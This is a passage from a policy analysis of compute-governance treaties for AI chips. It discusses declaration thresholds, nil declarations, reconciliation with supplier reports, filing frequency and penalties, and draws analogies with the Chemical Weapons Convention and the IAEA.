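|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 | Scher and colleagues | 20 kW | Three servers in an ordinary building |
| About 100 | *A Narrow Path* | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| About 1,000 | *Keep the Future Human* | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hotel or hospital |
| Thousands | Baker and colleagues | Several MW | Distinctive cooling towers only from about 10 MW |

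A low declaration threshold covers more hardware but is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found all those above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They warn that their estimate of what outsiders can detect rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

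Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would also give officials at least seven times as many data centres to consider. According to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023 and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most of these sites probably hold few AI chips, but someone would have to check.

Owners can easily evade a high threshold by splitting up their hardware. If the threshold were 1,000 chips per site, an owner with 900 chips at each of ten sites would have 9,000 chips and nothing to declare. Harack and colleagues want the rules to cover small sites too, because they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues instead count all the chips that one organisation controls, wherever they are. Their rule is better for a small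 government because the owner adds up the chips. It resembles the national totals for chemicals, which include importers too small to matter individually, but officials would not have to survey every server room.

Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest sites. States could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Small states would have the most time, since few of them host large data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this order would also give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them. Supplier reports from the first day would reduce that risk for new chips, but not for those already in place.

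### Exempting states with little compute

A treaty could excuse a state from filing if it hosts less than a set amount of compute. The case for this is strongest where the office that would file has only one or two people. Some states that file their chemical declarations late have only trade totals to report, so the OPCW spends time chasing figures that probably concern small quantities. An exemption would let the staff of a compute agreement concentrate on states with more hardware.

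The argument against exempting states with fewer than 1,000 chips is that owners could move chips there to avoid reporting them, since developers can use chips remotely. If 40 exempt states each hosted just under 1,000 chips, almost 40,000 would go undeclared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the related assessment that monitors would very probably know about large clusters, while violators might use small secret data centres.

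Most companies would have little incentive to move abroad to avoid reporting, because reporting costs little compared with moving servers, finding power and hiring staff in a new country. A developer trying to evade a limit on training would have a much stronger incentive, and an agreement has to be designed with that developer in mind.

A short form is safer than a full exemption. A state below the limit could use it to confirm each year that it had checked with its electricity companies and customs office and found no declarable site. Suppliers would still report deliveries to the state, which would begin full reporting if those deliveries passed the limit. Second-hand chips could arrive unnoticed, so the state should also list purchases from resellers on the form.

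### Nil declarations and the on-time rate

Suppose an agreement has 100 members, and 30 of them host declarable sites. Of these 30, 24 file on time, three file late and three send nothing. The other 70 have nothing to declare. The table shows what information the regime would have at the end of the year if nil declarations were voluntary and nobody sent one, and if they were compulsory. In the last column, 58 of the 70 comply on time and 12 ignore the rule.

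| | Voluntary | Compulsory, all 70 comply | Compulsory, 58 of 70 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations received | 27 | 97 | 85 |
| Silent members | 73 | 3 | 15 |
| On time, as a share of those that filed | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| On time, as a share of all that had to file | Unknown | 94% | 82% |
| Possible number of host states | 27 to 100 | 27 to 30 | 27 to 42 |
| Possible on-time rate of host states | 24% to 89% | 80% to 89% | 57% to 89% |

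The true on-time rate of the host states is 80 per cent (24 of 30). If notices were voluntary, the OPCW's method would give 89 per cent, or 100 per cent before the three late declarations arrived. The three missing states would be among 73 states that had submitted nothing, and readers of the published figures could not identify them.

Compulsory notices would narrow the search to three or 15 states, which is a large gain even if compliance is imperfect. The OPCW's success with overdue initial declarations suggests that small states can file such notices. A state with nothing to report could use a form as simple as the OPCW's checklist.

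A nil declaration is weak because an official can tick "No" without looking. The short form described above would help, because the official would have to say where they looked. A false "No" would also be a specific statement that could be checked against suppliers' figures, whereas silence under a voluntary rule would leave no statement to check.

Compulsory notices can make the headline rate misleading in a different way. In the middle column, the rate rises to 94 per cent mainly because 70 states with no hardware filed an easy form. The regime should therefore publish separate figures for states with and without hardware, name the states that have sent nothing, and count a declaration as on time only if every part has arrived. It should also count declarations on the same date each year.

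The share of delivered chips that have been declared would measure coverage better than any count of states, but the number delivered is uncertain too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. The regime could publish the share as a range, alongside the count of states.

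### Matching reports from suppliers and exporters

Trade figures for chemicals match best under Schedule 1, where both governments give notice before a shipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies the same approach to chips. States would announce every planned transfer at least 14 days ahead, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each one. For international transfers, the sending and receiving states would agree on the route and who has custody.

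Reporting each shipment should produce better data than yearly totals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention handles only a few dozen shipments of Schedule 1 chemicals a year. Requiring prior approval for every chip sale could create a long queue, and small importing states would have to answer many more letters. It would be more manageable to require notice only for large chip shipments, with serial numbers included.

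Some of the checks could begin without a treaty. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. They think these methods could be in place within about a year. The US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the methods could also help monitor an international agreement. Other governments might be reluctant to rely on records that the United States controls, so an agreement would need a copy of the data outside US control.

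In a hypothetical case, a state declares 6,000 chips, with 4,000 in one data centre and 2,000 in another. Suppliers report delivering 9,000 to buyers in the country. Inspectors who visited both sites would count 6,000 chips and find nothing wrong with the declaration. Officials would see the gap of 3,000 if they compared the declaration with the suppliers' total for the country. If the suppliers also reported serial numbers and buyers, officials could identify the missing chips and the firms that bought them.

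The agreement's secretariat should put the question privately to the state's national office and ask the suppliers to check for double counting. The national office would then write to the two operators and the buyers. It could work through the explanations in this order.

| Explanation | Chips | Evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived after the counting date, or not yet installed | 1,100 | Delivery and installation dates | None; they belong in the next declaration |
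| Resold abroad | 700 | Export papers and the other state's declaration | Add the export to both states' records |
| In sites too small to declare | 450 | Owners' inventories | None |
| Returned to the supplier as faulty | 50 | Supplier's returns records | Supplier lowers its total |
| In tenants' servers that an operator did not count | 600 | Tenant list and serial numbers | State amends its declaration |
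| Unexplained | 100 | Visit to the last known buyer | Depends on the result |

The first four explanations account for 2,300 chips and involve no omission from the state's declaration. The fifth is an omission, but an easy one to make when chips are colocated. The state's amended declaration lists 6,600 chips, and only 100 are still missing. Those 100 could form a cluster that someone should have declared if the threshold is 16 chips, but they might be legal if it is 1,000.

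Two more rules would make these answers harder to fake. The treaty could specify whether uninstalled chips count, since otherwise a declarant could report a crate of chips as "not yet installed" for years. It could also adopt a rule from the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Even if a declaration matched the suppliers' records, it could still be incomplete, because those records would list smuggled chips under another country or under a buyer who no longer has them.

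### How often to file

If yearly declarations are due 90 days after the year ends, chips installed in early January might not be declared until the end of March the following year, almost 15 months later. That delay may be acceptable for a chemical plant that operates for decades, but it is long for AI hardware, because a large cluster can do a great deal of training in a few days.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to do the amount of training their treaty would ban. At the same efficiency, the 3,000 missing chips in the invented case would need about four days if they were all H100s in one cluster, so even a 90-day report would arrive too late to prevent it. Filing more often shortens how long hardware can go unnoticed, but only notice before delivery or monitoring of the chips themselves could give a warning in time.

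Frequent reports also multiply the work. The secretariat would have to collect 120 declarations a year if the 30 host states in the earlier example filed quarterly, and 400 if all 100 members had to, including those with nothing to declare. A state with one data centre could probably repeat last quarter's figures in an hour, but a state with several colocation sites would have to ask every tenant again and might never finish one round before the next began.

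The IAEA offers a partial model. States with an agreement called an Additional Protocol must report formally once a year, but Krawec notes that they may volunteer information monthly or quarterly. A voluntary scheme for compute would be useful, though states with capable offices and little to hide would be the most likely to join.

It makes more sense to ask for frequent reports from those best able to produce them. Suppliers could report deliveries every month, since they already keep sales records. Owners of very large clusters could update their figures every quarter and report any big addition before switching it on. A small state would file once a year and otherwise answer questions only when a supplier reported a large delivery.

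Notices of changes during the year have been a weak point for chemicals. But suppliers record chip deliveries, so the secretariat could learn of a delivery before the next declaration.

### When help gives way to penalties

The OPCW's experience supports personal contact as the first response to a missing declaration, but not waiting indefinitely for an answer, as the Executive Council in effect did after its 2007 decision. A compute agreement needs a deadline by which somebody must decide whether a state that has not answered is unable or unwilling to do so.

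Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. An international body could ask for clarification, investigate a specific question, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, ask for a temporary shutdown of a cluster, and finally impose partial penalties. They also note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it conceals one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The table applies these ideas to late and missing declarations.

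| Situation | First response | Grounds for a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| State warns that it will be late | New date and an offer of staff | Repeated delays after refusing help |
| Silent state with no known deliveries | Telephone call and help with the nil form | Persistent refusal to answer |
| Silent state with 3,000 chips delivered | Letter listing the chips, then a visit | Refusing the visit or giving false records |
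| State files, but inspectors find an undeclared site | Request for an explanation and an amendment | Evidence of concealment, or the same omission again |

A fixed timetable would stop officials from putting off the decision. The secretariat could call on the first day after the deadline, offer to send staff after two weeks, and refer the case to the governing body after 120 days. The governing body would then have to vote on whether to extend the deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has an automatic rule of this kind for unpaid contributions.

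Penalizing lateness alone would still be a mistake, because a government that hid a site and filed on time would escape punishment. But the scholars who doubt that help is enough have a stronger case here than with chemicals. A state loses little by reporting a few tonnes of imported triethanolamine, whereas limits on AI could make it give up a commercial or military advantage. A government with that much at stake may accept every offer of help and still hide its chips, so the final stages have to include real penalties.

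Scher and colleagues propose that if inspectors cannot establish that chips comply with the treaty, the state must switch the chips off until inspectors can. This would be more proportionate than suspending the state's vote, because it affects only those chips, but it would do nothing about sites that inspectors had not found.

### Whether access to chips depends on filing

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chip sales would normally be allowed to members and refused to other states, which gives states a reason to join. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states.

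A treaty could go further and withhold new chips from a member that had not filed its declaration. This rule has not been tested under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade with non-members but lets a member that sends no declaration keep buying. The rule would have the advantage of penalising states most when they import a lot of hardware, and companies waiting for chips would press their government to file, but it would not penalise a state that imported no chips.

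The rule is open to serious objections. A hospital or university could lose access to equipment because one official had left. Countries that make chips could use missing paperwork as a pretext to squeeze a rival, while facing no comparable threat themselves. Some buyers would turn to smugglers, whose deliveries are not declared. The rule would also have little immediate effect on a state that already had the chips it wanted, because chips last for years.

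These objections are strongest against an automatic ban that starts the day after a deadline. A hold on large new deliveries would be easier to defend if it began only after the secretariat had offered help and the state had refused it or stopped replying. The governing body could exempt medical and university orders, and should lift the hold as soon as it receives a complete declaration. Existing chips could keep running unless there is evidence of a violation.

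A hold on deliveries does not prevent remote use. Scher and colleagues would let people in non-member states rent monitored chips in member states, although they mention a ban on such rentals as a possible next step. For a member that cannot yet file, renting may be the best temporary solution. Its universities and companies could keep working with AI, and the state hosting the chips would have to declare them.
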